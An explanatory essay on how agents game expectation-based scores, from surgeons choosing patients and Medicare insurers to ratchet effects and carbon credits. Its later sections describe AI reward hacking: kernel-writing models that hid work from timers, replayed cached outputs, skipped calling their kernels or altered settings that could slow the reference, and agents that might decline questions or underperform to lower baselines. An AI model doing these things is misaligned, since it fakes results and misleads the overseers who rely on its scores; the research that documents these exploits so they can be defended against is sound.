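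## Choosing the cases on which one is judged

A surgeon can keep honest records and still lower their risk-adjusted death rate by turning away patients who seem sicker in person than their recorded risk factors suggest. New York's risk-adjusted report cards on bypass surgery gave surgeons a reason to do this, as did those Pennsylvania began publishing in 1992.

In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) searched Medicare records from 1987 to 1994 for signs that surgeons had become choosier about patients. They measured how ill patients were by the cost of their hospital care in the previous year. For comparison, they used patients admitted with a heart attack, whom surgeons could not select. Most bypass operations are planned and a surgeon can decline them, but a heart attack is an emergency, so report cards shouldn't affect who arrives at the hospital.

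| Average hospital spending in the previous year | 1990 | 1994 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bypass patients, New York and Pennsylvania | $4,850 | $4,511 | −7.0% |
| Bypass patients, other states | $3,657 | $3,660 | +0.1% |
| Heart attack patients, New York and Pennsylvania | $3,110 | $3,373 | +8.5% |
| Heart attack patients, other states | $2,660 | $2,910 | +9.4% |

After allowing for differences between hospitals, they estimate that the report cards led to bypasses being done on patients who were 3.7% to 5.3% less ill. The share of heart attack patients who had a bypass within a year also rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from about 13%, and all the extra operations went to people who had not been in hospital the year before. Among sicker patients, the rate of readmission with heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from 9.4%, though the evidence on deaths was mixed.

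Earlier studies had concluded that New York's report cards greatly improved care, but they covered only people who had the operation. When Dranove and colleagues limited their analysis in the same way, they found that deaths within a year fell by about one percentage point. They attribute this drop to the healthier mix of patients.

The formula failed to prevent this partly because doctors know things about their patients that it leaves out. It may include whether a patient has diabetes, for example, but not how severe it is. Better data wouldn't remove every reason to be selective, though. Results for very sick patients are harder to predict, and a run of bad luck can ruin a surgeon's reputation, while good luck brings no comparable benefit. If skill matters most in difficult cases, less skilled surgeons also have a reason to take only easy ones, where their results can be almost as good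 as the best surgeons'.

One good effect of the report cards was that teaching hospitals treated a larger share of the sickest patients. Dranove and colleagues caution that they measured only the first few years, and that hospitals may improve over a longer period.

### Insurers and people who are cheap for their risk score

Private Medicare plans can't refuse applicants, but they can decide where to advertise and which extra benefits to offer. Before 2004, Medicare paid them mainly according to members' age, sex and similar traits, which explained about 1% of the variation in people's costs. The diagnosis-based formula introduced that year explained 11%. Insurers can probably predict at least 20% of the variation.

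Brown, Duggan and colleagues (2014) argue in *How does risk selection respond to risk adjustment?* that a better risk-adjustment formula can increase the government's overpayments. In their example, a third of the population is healthy, a third has cancer in remission and a third is having chemotherapy. It costs the insurer money to attract a particular group, and finding the cheaper cancer patients, those in remission, costs more than finding healthy people.

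| | Healthy | In remission | Chemotherapy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of care | 5 | 6 | 13 |
| Cost of attracting the group | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Profit with a flat payment of 8 | 2 | 0 | −7 |
| Risk-adjusted payment | 5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Profit with the risk-adjusted payment | −1 | 1.5 | −5.5 |

Under the flat payment, the insurer recruits healthy people, and the government pays 8 for care that costs 5. Under risk adjustment, it recruits people in remission, and the government pays 9.5 for care that costs 6. The overpayment rises from 3 to 3.5, even though the insurer's profit falls. If the two cancer groups cost 7 and 12 instead, the overpayment falls to 2.5. Whether it rises or falls depends on how much costs vary among people with the same score, and they vary most among the sick. Thomas Scully, who ran Medicare from 2001 to 2003, said "you can't make an $8,000 margin when Medicare is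 paying you $8,000."

Brown and colleagues compared people who switched to private plans with people who stayed in traditional Medicare, using survey and claims data up to 2006. After the reform, the switchers' risk scores rose, closing about a third of the gap with the stayers. But their annual costs fell by more than $1,200 relative to those scores. The two changes roughly cancelled out, so the plans kept attracting people who cost less than the stayers, by about the same amount as before.

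One of the formula's categories suggests how this could happen. It combined breast, prostate and colorectal cancer, although treating breast cancer costs about $1,900 a year less than treating prostate cancer. After the reform, women in that category, but not men, became more likely to join private plans. An insurer could produce this pattern without seeing anyone's medical records.

Their evidence that total overpayments rose is weaker. Using death rates as a stand-in for costs, they estimate that selection added $317 per member per year. The total reaches $736 to $988 only when they include general payment increases that Medicare introduced over the same period. In their abstract, they say more cautiously that they found no evidence of a net reduction.

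Newhouse, Huang and Price (2012) were more favourable, concluding that the new formula, together with a rule that stopped members from leaving their plans month by month, had largely succeeded in reducing selection. The gaps between switchers and stayers in predicted spending and in adjusted death rates had both narrowed. Brown and colleagues also found the narrowing in predicted spending, and their model predicts it, so it is consistent with both accounts. The narrowing in death rates is harder to reconcile with Brown and colleagues' account. In *How Much Favorable Selection Is Left in Medicare Advantage?*, Newhouse, Price and colleagues (2015) again found that the reforms had markedly reduced overpayment from selection. They thought that some of what remained reflected lasting differences between the two kinds of coverage rather than new tactics by insurers.

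Timing may explain part of the disagreement. Brown and colleagues' data end when the new formula still determined only three-quarters of the payment. They also point out that insurers have less reason to be selective when all payments are generous. If the government adds 20% to every payment in their example, the insurer earns more by accepting everyone than by searching for people in remission. Higher payments may therefore explain some of the later decline in selection.

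MedPAC projects that selection will add $57 billion to Medicare's payments in 2026, or about 11%, more than twice as much as coding intensity. Part of this selection may arise without any effort by insurers, since some people use less care than others in the same state of health, and people who expect to need many specialists may avoid a plan with a limited network. In the survey that Brown and colleagues used, members of private plans who were in poor health were less satisfied than those in good health and more likely to leave.

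MedPAC's method relies heavily on people who switch from traditional Medicare, who make up only about a third of private plans' members. In *Advancing the measurement of favorable selection in Medicare Advantage*, Bozzi, Caplan and colleagues (2026) used insurers' records of care to compare switchers with other members. They estimated that selection raised payments by 4.9% to 5.8% in 2020 to 2022, while their attempt to replicate MedPAC's method gave 8.2% to 8.8%. All of them work for the insurer Humana. The records also contain no prices and may omit some care. But the objection about switchers is reasonable, and even their lower estimates imply a large overpayment.

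Selection is hard to eliminate because a few people account for so much of the spending. Health Affairs Forefront's *MedPAC Findings Versus the Insurance Industry* (2026) reports that, after risk adjustment, average spending is about three and a half times the median and 70% of people spend less than the average. Medicare pays the average, so a plan gains on most of its members and profits overall if it doesn't enroll some of the very expensive ones. Brown and colleagues calculated that 77% of people cost less than predicted under both the old formula and the new one.

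The expected cost is also based on people who stayed in traditional Medicare, so it could rise as the cheaper ones leave. Crow and Fiedler (2025), in *Will Medicare Advantage's Rise Strengthen or Weaken Favorable Selection?*, explain why this needn't widen the cost gap between traditional Medicare and private plans. A person about to switch tends to cost more than the average private plan member and less than the average person who stays. When that person moves, both averages rise, so the gap grows only if the average in traditional Medicare rises faster. They estimate that halving traditional Medicare's market share from its 2022 level would leave the risk-adjusted cost gap almost unchanged or reduce it by up to 0.6%.

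### Job training and school classes

Caseworkers in American job-training programmes had more direct control over their cases than insurers do. Under a 1982 law, more than 620 local agencies trained people on low incomes, with room for only 1% to 3% of those eligible. The government judged each agency partly by the share of its trainees who had a job 13 weeks after leaving. It lowered the target for agencies that enrolled people with worse prospects. In 1992 and 1993, enrolling only high-school dropouts rather than none lowered an agency's target by 18.4 percentage points, other things being equal. By 1998, the reduction was 6.6 points.

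Courty, Kim and Marschke (2008), in *Curbing cream-skimming*, studied three changes in these adjustments between 1993 and 1998 and found that agencies enrolled more of a group when its allowance rose. The extra trainees were less successful, and a rise of one standard deviation in a group's allowance lowered its employment rate by about 2 points relative to other groups. This is what one would expect if caseworkers had been enrolling the most promising members of each group first.

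The adjustment therefore reduced cream-skimming between groups, but caseworkers could still cream-skim within them. It also let statisticians' errors affect who received training. Courty and colleagues describe the regressions behind the allowances as unstable, because many of the traits overlapped, and treat much of the change in the allowances from one period to the next as arbitrary. These arbitrary changes were useful for their study but could disadvantage applicants whose group had just lost its allowance.

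Teachers usually have less choice over their pupils than caseworkers have over their cases, but head teachers and parents also influence who ends up in which class. If a teacher regularly gets pupils who would have improved anyway, value-added scores credit the teacher with that improvement. Rothstein (2010), in *Teacher Quality in Educational Production*, tested for this by looking at pupils' gains from the year before, which a teacher cannot affect. In North Carolina, pupils' fifth-grade teacher assignments still predicted their fourth-grade gains, which suggests that schools sorted pupils in ways the expectation model missed.

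Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2014), in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers I*, compared the average results of whole grades as teachers moved between schools or grades, which avoids bias from how pupils are sorted between classrooms. Results changed almost exactly as the teachers' earlier value-added scores predicted, with an estimated bias of about 3% that was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Rothstein objected that teachers' moves coincided with changes in how well prepared the pupils were, which Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff disputed.

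Chetty and colleagues' result is good evidence that controlling for earlier test scores can remove most of the bias from ordinary sorting. It is less informative about a school where teachers' pay depends on value-added and teachers can influence their class lists. The surgeons in New York changed their behaviour only after the scores became public.

### What a score should reward when the agent chooses

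Wang, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Operationalizing Counterfactual Metrics*, model a regulator who sets a score and a hospital that decides whom to treat in order to maximise it. They compare three scores:

- average outcome = sum of treated patients' outcomes / number treated
- average gain = sum of (outcome − expected outcome without treatment) / number treated
- total gain = sum of (outcome − expected outcome without treatment)

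Suppose a hospital could operate on any of 300 patients, of whom 100 are mild cases, 100 moderate and 100 severe. Without surgery, 97 of the mild cases would survive, 80 of the moderate ones and 30 of the severe ones. With surgery, 96, 90 and 60 would survive.

| Score | Patients treated | Lives saved by treatment | Regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average outcome | Mild | −1 | 41 |
| Average gain | Severe | 30 | 10 |
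| Total gain | Moderate and severe | 40 | 0 |

Regret is the welfare lost compared with the best possible choice of patients. When the hospital is scored on average outcome, it operates on the patients who need it least, and one of them dies as a result. When it is scored on average gain, it no longer harms anyone, but it refuses the moderate cases because a gain of 10 points would lower its average. If it is scored on total gain, it does best by treating everyone who would benefit and nobody else.

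Wang and colleagues prove that total gain leads to zero regret if the regulator has an unbiased estimate of untreated outcomes and sees all the patient information that the hospital sees. Total gain would favour big hospitals in a league table. The regulator can correct for this by dividing by the number of patients who could have been treated, but dividing by the number who were treated would bring back the incentive to refuse moderate cases.

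Most hospital scores use a different baseline from theirs: the result an average hospital would get by treating the same patient. Suppose a weaker hospital saves 55 of 100 severely ill patients, while the average hospital would save 60. The weaker hospital gets a negative score for each of these patients and would score better by refusing them, even though surgery raises their chance of survival by 25 percentage points. Refusal helps patients who then go to a better hospital and harms those who go without surgery, and Dranove and colleagues found signs of both.

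The result changes when the hospital knows more than the regulator. For example, 100 patients might have the same recorded data, from which the formula correctly predicts that 50 would survive without surgery. The surgeon can tell that half are robust, with a 70% chance of surviving without it, and half are frail, with a 30% chance. With surgery, the robust patients would have a 60% chance and the frail ones a 45% chance.

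Although the formula is right on average, the surgeon earns 60 − 50 = +10 points for operating on a robust patient and 45 − 50 = −5 for operating on a frail one. The surgeon therefore operates only on the robust patients, who would have been better off without surgery. Per 100 patients, this loses 5 lives, whereas operating only on the frail patients would have saved 7.5, so the regret is 12.5 lives.

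Wang and colleagues use γ for the average size of the baseline error caused by what only the hospital knows. In this example, γ is 20 points. They prove that regret can't exceed 2γ, because the score misstates the true average gain for any choice of patients by at most γ. At worst, it overrates the hospital's choice by γ and underrates the best choice by γ. Comparing the two choices patient by patient lowers the limit to γ, and they construct cases that come arbitrarily close to it.

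An insurer's margin is the sum of predicted minus actual costs, so it has the form of a total gain. The people Brown and colleagues call cheap for their risk score correspond to a large γ.

To gauge the sizes involved, Wang and colleagues simulated agents on two medical datasets. One came from a trial in which 7,264 stroke patients received either aspirin alone or aspirin with heparin, a drug that prevents clots. They fitted a statistical model to the data and treated its predictions as the truth, so the results describe simulated choices, not the trial's findings. The other covered 300 horses with colic, some of which had surgery.

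| Score | Stroke patients treated | Regret, stroke | Regret, horses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average outcome | 0.01% | 0.0251 | 0.1477 |
| Average gain | 0.01% | 0.0250 | 0.1399 |
| Total gain, full information | 18.7% | 0 | 0 |
| Total gain, no patient information | 48.3% | 0.0741 | 0.0476 |
| Total gain, demographics only | 50.4% | 0.0891 | 0.0476 |

Adjusting the stroke baseline for demographics alone raised regret from 0.0741 to 0.0891. This can happen when the errors from two missing factors partly cancel, so that correcting only one increases the total error. The same adjustment made no difference for the horses. More complete information improved the stroke results, and knowing fewer than half of the 20 recorded features was enough for the regulator to reduce regret substantially.

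More worryingly, total gain with a poor baseline produced about three times as much regret in the stroke data as the crudest score, which rewards the average outcome. Under the average outcome, the agent treated almost nobody, which was nearly harmless because heparin helped few patients, and only slightly. Total gain gave the agent a reason to treat about half of them, and most of those it treated were worse off for it. A score that encourages more treatment therefore needs a better baseline. For the horses, which stood to gain more from the right treatment, total gain did better than the average outcome even without any patient information.

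### When a learner can steer its cases

A language model in ordinary RLHF doesn't choose its prompts, but an AI agent might choose jobs from a queue, influence what a user asks next or decline some questions. If the agent earns a residual reward, its choice of cases can affect that reward more than the quality of its work does.

Suppose an agent can do an easy task or a hard one. The expectation model predicts a success rate of 0.90 on the easy task, and the agent achieves 0.92, so it scores 0.02. On the hard task, the prediction is 0.30 and the agent achieves 0.50, so it scores 0.20. An agent that maximises this score will prefer the hard task, where it scores ten times as much even though it fails half the time.

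That may be the right choice. If both tasks are waiting and an ordinary worker will do whichever one the agent leaves, the expected number of successes is 0.50 + 0.90 = 1.40 when the agent takes the hard task and 0.92 + 0.30 = 1.22 when it takes the easy one. The residual rewards the agent for choosing the task where it adds most, provided the predictions are accurate. If an ordinary worker would actually succeed at the hard task half the time, the agent still scores 0.20 for taking it but contributes nothing extra.

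In a long conversation, the agent can create the hard task. A few leading suggestions could turn a user's simple request into a complicated project. No one else takes over the easy task, and the user's chance of success drops from 0.92 to 0.50. On the hard task, expected success is 0.30, so the agent scores 0.50 − 0.30 = +0.20 if each turn is treated as a separate case. An advantage that telescopes would also deduct the fall in expected success from 0.90 to 0.30, leaving the agent with −0.60 + 0.20 = −0.40.

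Learners steer towards whatever earns reward, at least in experiments with other kinds of reward. The household agents in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* did so by making their surroundings predictable. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, used roughly the opposite reward, encouraging agents to explore by rewarding prediction errors. When they put a television in a simulated maze and let the agent change the channel, it learned to reach the goal much more slowly, because the random pictures kept producing prediction errors. These experiments make steering under a residual reward plausible, but they don't measure how strong it would be.

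The simplest way to choose one's cases is to decline to answer some questions. Suppose a model receives its accuracy minus the expected accuracy on each question it answers, and zero on each one it declines. On one question, the expected accuracy is 0.90 and the model would be right 85% of the time, so answering lowers its score by 0.05 on average. On another, the expected accuracy is 0.20 and the model would be right 30% of the time, so answering raises its score by 0.10 on average. The model does best by answering only the second question, even though it would probably get that one wrong and the first one right.

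Based on Wang and colleagues' model, one could instead use as the baseline how well the user would do if the AI declined. If the user would answer the first question correctly 60% of the time without help, answering it scores +0.25. GRPO also avoids the problem when it treats a refusal as one more answer in the group. The reward model scores the refusal, and GRPO subtracts the same group mean from that score as from every other, so the AI can't escape a high expectation by declining.

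## Lowering an expectation built from one's own record

Many targets come from the agent's own past results. A shop has to beat last year's sales, or a factory has to emit less than it used to. The agent can improve its later scores by doing worse in the period that sets the target, even if it keeps honest records and takes every case that comes.

### How much of an extra sale a manager keeps

Suppose a shop's score each year is its sales minus a target. After each year, head office moves the target a fraction λ of the way towards the actual sales:

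next target = target + λ · (sales − target)

The manager makes one extra sale this year and then goes back to normal. The sale adds 1 to this year's score, but it also raises next year's target by λ. Each later revision removes a fraction λ of that increase, so the target is λ(1 − λ) too high the year after, then λ(1 − λ)², and so on. If the manager values a point next year at δ times a point now, the later losses come to

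δλ + δ²λ(1 − λ) + δ³λ(1 − λ)² + … = δλ / (1 − δ + δλ)

Subtracting this from 1 gives the share of the extra sale that the manager keeps:

(1 − δ) / (1 − δ + δλ)

With δ = 0.9 and λ = 0.5, that is 0.1/0.55, or 18%.

| Share kept | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| δ = 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| δ = 0.5 | 91% | 67% | 50% |
| δ = 0.9 | 53% | 18% | 10% |
| δ = 0.99 | 9% | 2% | 1% |

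Without discounting, the losses from higher later targets would add up to exactly 1, cancelling the point earned from the extra sale. The manager therefore gains only by having the point early, as with an interest-free loan. This is the ratchet effect, and it weakens effort most in the managers who care most about the future. It also shrinks the reward for lasting improvements. At δ = 0.9, selling one more unit every year is worth 10 points under a score based on raw sales and 1.8 points under this one.

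However, the share never falls below zero. When the target moves this way, a manager loses more from a deliberately bad year than they gain from it later.

A fixed base year removes that limit. If one year's sales set the target for the next five years, each sale held back in the base year adds a point in all five. The manager gains 5 points, or 3.7 when discounted at δ = 0.9, and loses at most 1. Managers can't lower the target this way if the base year ended before anyone knew of the scheme. But that year goes out of date, and they have a reason to hold back sales again as soon as they can guess which year will replace it.

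### Factories that made more waste gas

With pollution the incentive is reversed, because a factory gains from having emitted more. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, a factory could earn a credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in other gases, that it kept out of the air. It could sell the credit to a buyer who used it instead of cutting emissions at home. Some of the most profitable credits came from HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that forms as waste when factories make the refrigerant HCFC-22.

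According to Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests* (2016), factories could destroy HFC-23 for less than €1 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent, while credits peaked at over €24 in 2008. Nineteen projects earned more than 540 million credits under the Clean Development Mechanism, the treaty's scheme for developing countries.

The article reports a study of 12 of these projects in China and Mexico by the think tank Resources for the Future. Some plants had raised their refrigerant output between 2001 and 2004, the years regulators used for the baseline, and later received credits for more than they had cut. This is consistent with base-year gaming, but the plants may have been meeting demand. At other plants, output would have kept growing without the scheme, so the baseline was too low and they received too few credits. The study found that the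 two errors probably nearly cancelled out.

This result is weak evidence about schemes with thinner margins. The plants with unfavourable baselines took part only because destroying the gas was cheap. If it had cost nearly as much as a credit was worth, those plants would have had reason to drop out, leaving the plants with inflated baselines. The researchers warned that the finding might not apply more widely.

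Independent carbon-market specialist Lambert Schneider had earlier found more direct evidence that credits changed behaviour. He reports in *Perverse incentives under the CDM* that plants generated significantly less HFC-23 when they could not claim credits for destroying it.

In 2015, Schneider and Anja Kollmuss published a study of four Russian plants in Joint Implementation, a parallel scheme for industrialised countries. The plants burned HFC-23 or sulphur hexafluoride (SF₆), another waste gas. Nothing else required them to burn the gas, so the emissions they avoided equalled the amount they generated. A plant could therefore raise its baseline by generating more waste, and collect the extra credits in the same year. Schneider said in Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases* that these gases earned "thousands of credits for every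 tonne destroyed".

Yeo (2015), in *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme*, reports that the four plants earned 54 million credits. At one of them, the rate at which SF₆ formed as waste rose from a historical 2% to 16.9% after the plant began claiming credits. Three of the plants had dropped safeguards from their project rules, and the fourth had never had any. Carbon Pulse's *Three-quarters of JI offsets unlikely to have led to GHG cuts* reports that the three projects removed the safeguards in 2011 and raised gas production to unprecedented levels.

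Kollmuss told The Daily Star (*Carbon credits like ‘printing money’*) that the researchers could point to the facts but could not prove fraud. Whatever the motive, a cap at the plant's old rate of 2% would have removed any payment for the extra waste. A plant's own record can therefore also protect a scheme, as long as it dates from before the payments began.

### Store managers and schools

Sales targets in retail stores are a closer match to the formula. Bouwens and Kroos (2011), in *Target ratcheting and effort reduction*, studied store managers whose targets depended on the previous year's sales. Managers who did well in the first three quarters reduced their sales activity in the last one, and those who did so were more likely to beat the next year's target. The second finding shows that holding back helps managers beat the next target, but a slow quarter caused by bad luck would help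 them too, because it also lowers that target. The evidence that managers held back deliberately therefore comes mostly from the first finding.

Evidence from senior managers points the other way. *The Ratchet Effect* (Matejka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer, 2022) used nine annual surveys of senior managers, from 2011 to 2019, and found that targets rose after good years but managers rated the new targets as easier than before. Suppose a manager with a target of 100 sells 120 thanks to a new product, and the target rises to 110. The next year will be easier as long as the product keeps selling. A rise in the target discourages effort only if it exceeds the rise in what the manager can expect to achieve anyway. Matejka and colleagues conclude that the tests in earlier research can give the wrong answer, and they reject the ratchet effect for the managers they surveyed. The published version, *The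 Ratchet Effect* (2024), adds that the result was stronger where companies could make credible long-term commitments, which in the formula would mean a smaller λ.

Companies also tend to raise targets after success by more than they lower them after failure, if they lower them at all, according to earlier studies summarised in LSE Business Review. This gives managers a reason to stop once they reach the target, but it makes deliberately having a terrible year even less attractive than under the formula.

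Schools allow a better test, because only some of them have to meet the targets their own results create. North Carolina judged its schools by value-added, so a pupil's good result in one year raised the result expected of that pupil in the next. If a school ends at fifth grade, another school has to meet its pupils' sixth-grade targets, whereas a school that runs to eighth grade has to meet them itself. In the formula, δ is zero for fifth-graders at the school that ends there.

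Macartney (2016), in *The Dynamic Effects of Educational Accountability*, used these differences in grade span and found that schools held back less when they had less time left with their pupils, as the formula predicts. The method compares several differences at once, so a lasting gap between the two kinds of school would not produce this result. Schools can hold back by moving good teachers to other grades or by putting in less effort, and Macartney attributes the effect mainly to effort.

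Pupils may lose less than the drop in effort suggests, because a school trying to keep its future targets low would cut last-minute cramming first. Both cramming and real learning raise the next target, but only real learning lasts long enough to help pupils meet it.

In England, teachers assess children in their first weeks at primary school, at age four or five, and the government plans to use the results as a baseline for measuring their progress at 11. A school would look better if its new pupils did badly on the first assessment. The government does not give schools the children's marks, which makes it harder to aim for a particular baseline, but a teacher can still encourage children less during the test. The first children to take the compulsory version will not finish primary school until 2028, so nobody knows yet how much schools have lowered their own baselines.

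### Why an ordinary training update ignores the next baseline

A reinforcement learner can face the same kind of target. Suppose a model's reward for each answer is the answer's score minus a running average of the model's past scores. The average starts at 5 and moves halfway towards each new score. A good answer scores 6 and earns +1, while a poor one scores 2 and earns −3. After the poor answer, the average falls to 3.5, so the next good answer earns +2.5 instead of +1.

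The poor answer made those extra 1.5 points possible, but the update gives it no credit for them. A standard update for an answer is based only on the rewards that follow within the same episode. The training program changes the running average between episodes, so the update doesn't count the average's later effects. The discount factor γ can be close to 1, but it applies only to later steps in the same episode. Across updates, δ is zero, so the first row of the table applies and the learner keeps 100% of each improvement.

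PPO and GRPO are even less vulnerable to a learner lowering its own expected score. Even a learner that planned ahead would gain nothing by lowering a PPO critic's prediction, and GRPO's group mean uses no past scores that a learner could have lowered.

The motive can return if something outside the update compares results over a longer period. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike demonstrated a related effect in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020). At each step, a simple learner could take a small bonus or pass it up to earn more at the next step. Its training counted only the immediate reward, so it should always have taken the bonus, and with an ordinary policy update it learned to. They then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and repeatedly replaces the worst performers with copies of the best. Learners now often passed up the bonus,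 because those that did earned more in total and were kept. One remedy was to keep moving learners between environments, so that a learner's earlier choices didn't affect its own later rewards.

There seems to be no published test of this kind that uses the learner's own record as the baseline. A developer would be using such a baseline if they chose between two training recipes by how much a model improves from its first checkpoint to its last.

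| | First checkpoint | Last checkpoint | Improvement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recipe A | 60 | 70 | 10 |
| Recipe B | 40 | 65 | 25 |

The developer picks B, which produces the worse model. If this happens repeatedly, recipes with poor starts will spread even though no update rewards a poor start. A model could also underperform on purpose if it knew its test results would set a later target.

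### Paying for a better second attempt

Some training puts the baseline and the outcome into a single episode, where credit can flow back from one to the other. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues did this in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Their model answered a question, received a request to look for mistakes, and answered again. Besides rewarding both attempts, they added a bonus for improvement. With r₁ and r₂ for the two rewards and α for the size of the bonus, the total is

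r₁ + r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁) = (1 − α)r₁ + (1 + α)r₂

If α is greater than 1, a better first attempt lowers the total. With α = 10, a model that answers correctly both times earns 2, while one that gets the first answer wrong and the second right earns 11. Kumar and colleagues recommended an α well above 1, because their main problem was a model that left its first answer unchanged.

The training had two safeguards. An initial stage improved the second attempt while keeping the first close to what the starting model would have written, and the later stage kept a penalty for drifting from the starting model. How strongly the bonus affects the first attempt also depends on how the training software assigns credit for the bonus.

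The model does not seem to have learned to fail its first attempt on purpose. On competition maths problems, training raised the share of correct first attempts from 52.6% to 60.0%, and of correct second attempts from 41.4% to 64.4%. These figures rule out wholesale sabotage of the first attempt, but the model could still have held back slightly.

A smaller bonus can remove the incentive to start badly. If the model receives r₁ for the first attempt and r₂ − r₁ for the second, the total is r₂, regardless of the first score. The r₁ terms cancel just as the potentials do in Ng, Harada and Russell's reward shaping, which is why that shaping doesn't change which policy is optimal.

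A more recent method, described in *Dr. Kernel* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), rewards the quality of the code at each turn instead of its improvement. Models write GPU kernels and revise them over several turns, and earlier turns also get credit for the rewards of later ones. Suppose a model could score 1 on the first turn and 2 on the second, for a total of 3. Deliberately failing the first turn would lower the total to 2, whereas it would raise a reward for improvement alone from 1 to 2. The model can still benefit from a rough first draft, but only if the draft leads to better code later.

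### Code rewarded for beating a reference

GPU kernels bring in another kind of baseline, the running time of a reference program. The usual measure is

speedup = reference time / kernel time

A model can raise this ratio by writing faster code, by making its code appear to run faster, or by slowing the reference. The two programs often run on the same chip and within the same process, so the model's code may be able to affect both measurements, even though the reference is not a record of the model's past work.

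In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on KernelBench, a set of 250 kernel-writing tasks, using the speedup as the reward. Early in training, 82 of the 250 programs exploited the timer. A graphics chip can run several queues of tasks, called streams, but the timer tracked only the main one. The programs put their work on other streams, so the timer stopped before the work had finished. The average speedup appeared to be 18-fold.

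Li and colleagues changed the timer to wait for every stream, but they also found other exploits:

- Some programs returned a placeholder instead of an answer, and did the calculation only when the checker looked at it, after the clock had stopped.
- Some reduced the size of the problem, for instance by processing a smaller batch of data.
- Some stored earlier results and returned them when a new input occupied the same place in memory. The stored answers were wrong, but occasionally close enough to pass.

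The researchers added a second model to check sudden jumps in reward against a growing database of known exploits, and limited how far any single reward could differ from the rest of its group. They also remeasured suspiciously large speedups on another chip. The final model achieved an average speedup of 3.12x and a median of 1.42x.

Other work has found much the same range of tricks. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) rejected 589 submissions from AI agents, 14.5% of the total. The four most common exploits were:

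| Exploit | Submissions |
| --- | --- |
| Calculating at lower precision than the task required | 259 |
| Replacing the timing functions | 134 |
| Hiding work on streams that the timer did not watch | 100 |
| Storing correct results and replaying them during timing | 67 |

*HPCAgent-Bench* (2026) shows how much stored results can inflate a score. When its designers deliberately kept the inputs fixed, one model's program scored a speedup of 5,309 by returning the stored answer to an input it had already seen. Its speedup on new inputs was 20. With all the benchmark's protections in place, 54 of 10,633 graded submissions looked suspicious enough for manual inspection.

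The size of a speedup alone doesn't reveal an exploit. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) saw agents reach false speedups of more than 1,000 times by storing outputs. Under rules against this, the agents wrote a different kernel that really was 1,101 times as fast as its reference.

Copying the reference, as Baronio and colleagues' smaller model often did, is a quieter way to collect reward. In *Dr. Kernel*, a correct program earns 1 point plus its speedup, which Liu and colleagues cap at 3, so a copy, with a speedup of about 1, would earn 2 of the 4 available points. Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, used a flattening curve:

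reward = σ(1 + speedup − 1.8) for a correct program, and 0 for an incorrect one

The reference is the output of an automatic compiler. A program that matches the compiler's speed scores 0.55, one that doubles it scores 0.77, and no speedup, real or faked, can score more than 1. This cap limits how much a program can gain from a faked time, but a program that only matches the compiler still gets over half of the maximum score.

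Developers usually require the answer to contain a newly written kernel. Models have met that requirement by writing a kernel and never calling it. Liu and colleagues found such exploits in about 10% of an earlier model's answers to the simplest tasks. Their system checks that the new kernel runs, but a model can still pass this check by replacing one trivial operation and leaving the rest to the reference code. On harder tasks, 30.6% of the earlier model's programs were correct and at least as fast as the reference, but only 9.2% were at least 1.2 times as fast.

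Rewarding only the part of the speedup above 1 would give a copy of the reference no reward. But a model that cannot yet beat the reference would then get no more reward for correct code than for broken code, so early training might stall.

### Whether any model slowed the reference

Most of the documented exploits fake the result or copy the reference. None of those listed in *CUDA-L1* or *SOL-ExecBench* slows the reference down.

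*Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (Tam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest thing to an attempt at this. Its agents had 50 tries at improving each kernel. They saw their score after each try and could write down lessons for later ones, and only the best valid try counted. The model did not change between tries, but the notes did, so δ was no longer zero. An agent could have discovered that a change made in one try raised the score of the next.

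Some of the agents' programs included code to change numerical settings for the whole process, including the reference. One of these settings, TF32, speeds up matrix multiplication at a small loss of precision. An agent could switch it on to speed up its own program, or off to slow the reference. Tam and colleagues restore the settings before they time the reference, and reject programs that change them. They say this prevents both kinds of false speedup, but they do not report how often agents attempted either one, or any case in which a program succeeded in slowing the reference.

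Several things may explain why this exploit is rare. If the software times the reference first, a program can slow the reference only for later attempts, and an ordinary update gives the program no credit for those. If the slower reference applies to a whole group of answers, every speedup in the group rises by the same factor, which GRPO's division cancels. Some developers also time each reference only once. *Self-Evolving Algorithm-Design Agents* (2026) does this and stores the result, mainly to keep random variation in the timing out of the ratio. *CUDA-L1* was more exposed because it ran the reference and the new program repeatedly in random order for half an hour, so a program that left the chip in a slower state could have raised its own score.

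Models may also have had little need to slow a reference that was slow already. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *KernelBench-Verified*, noticed that the standard KernelBench reference runs with TF32 switched off, although users can turn it on with a single command. By their estimate, turning it on makes the reference more than 1.5 times as fast on 24% of the tasks. They tested seven leading models from May 2026 with the faster reference and with additional inputs to catch programs that worked only on the usual ones. (One such program, for a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, returned its input unchanged. The standard tests contained no negative numbers, and it scored a speedup of 374.)

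GPT-5.5, the best of the seven, had an average speedup of 1.43 under the standard procedure and 0.88 under the stricter one. On tasks that combine several operations, the faster reference reduced its average from 1.67 to 0.88, and the additional inputs then reduced it to 0.85. On single operations, the additional inputs came first and reduced the average from 1.37 to 1.17, and the faster reference then reduced it to 0.90.

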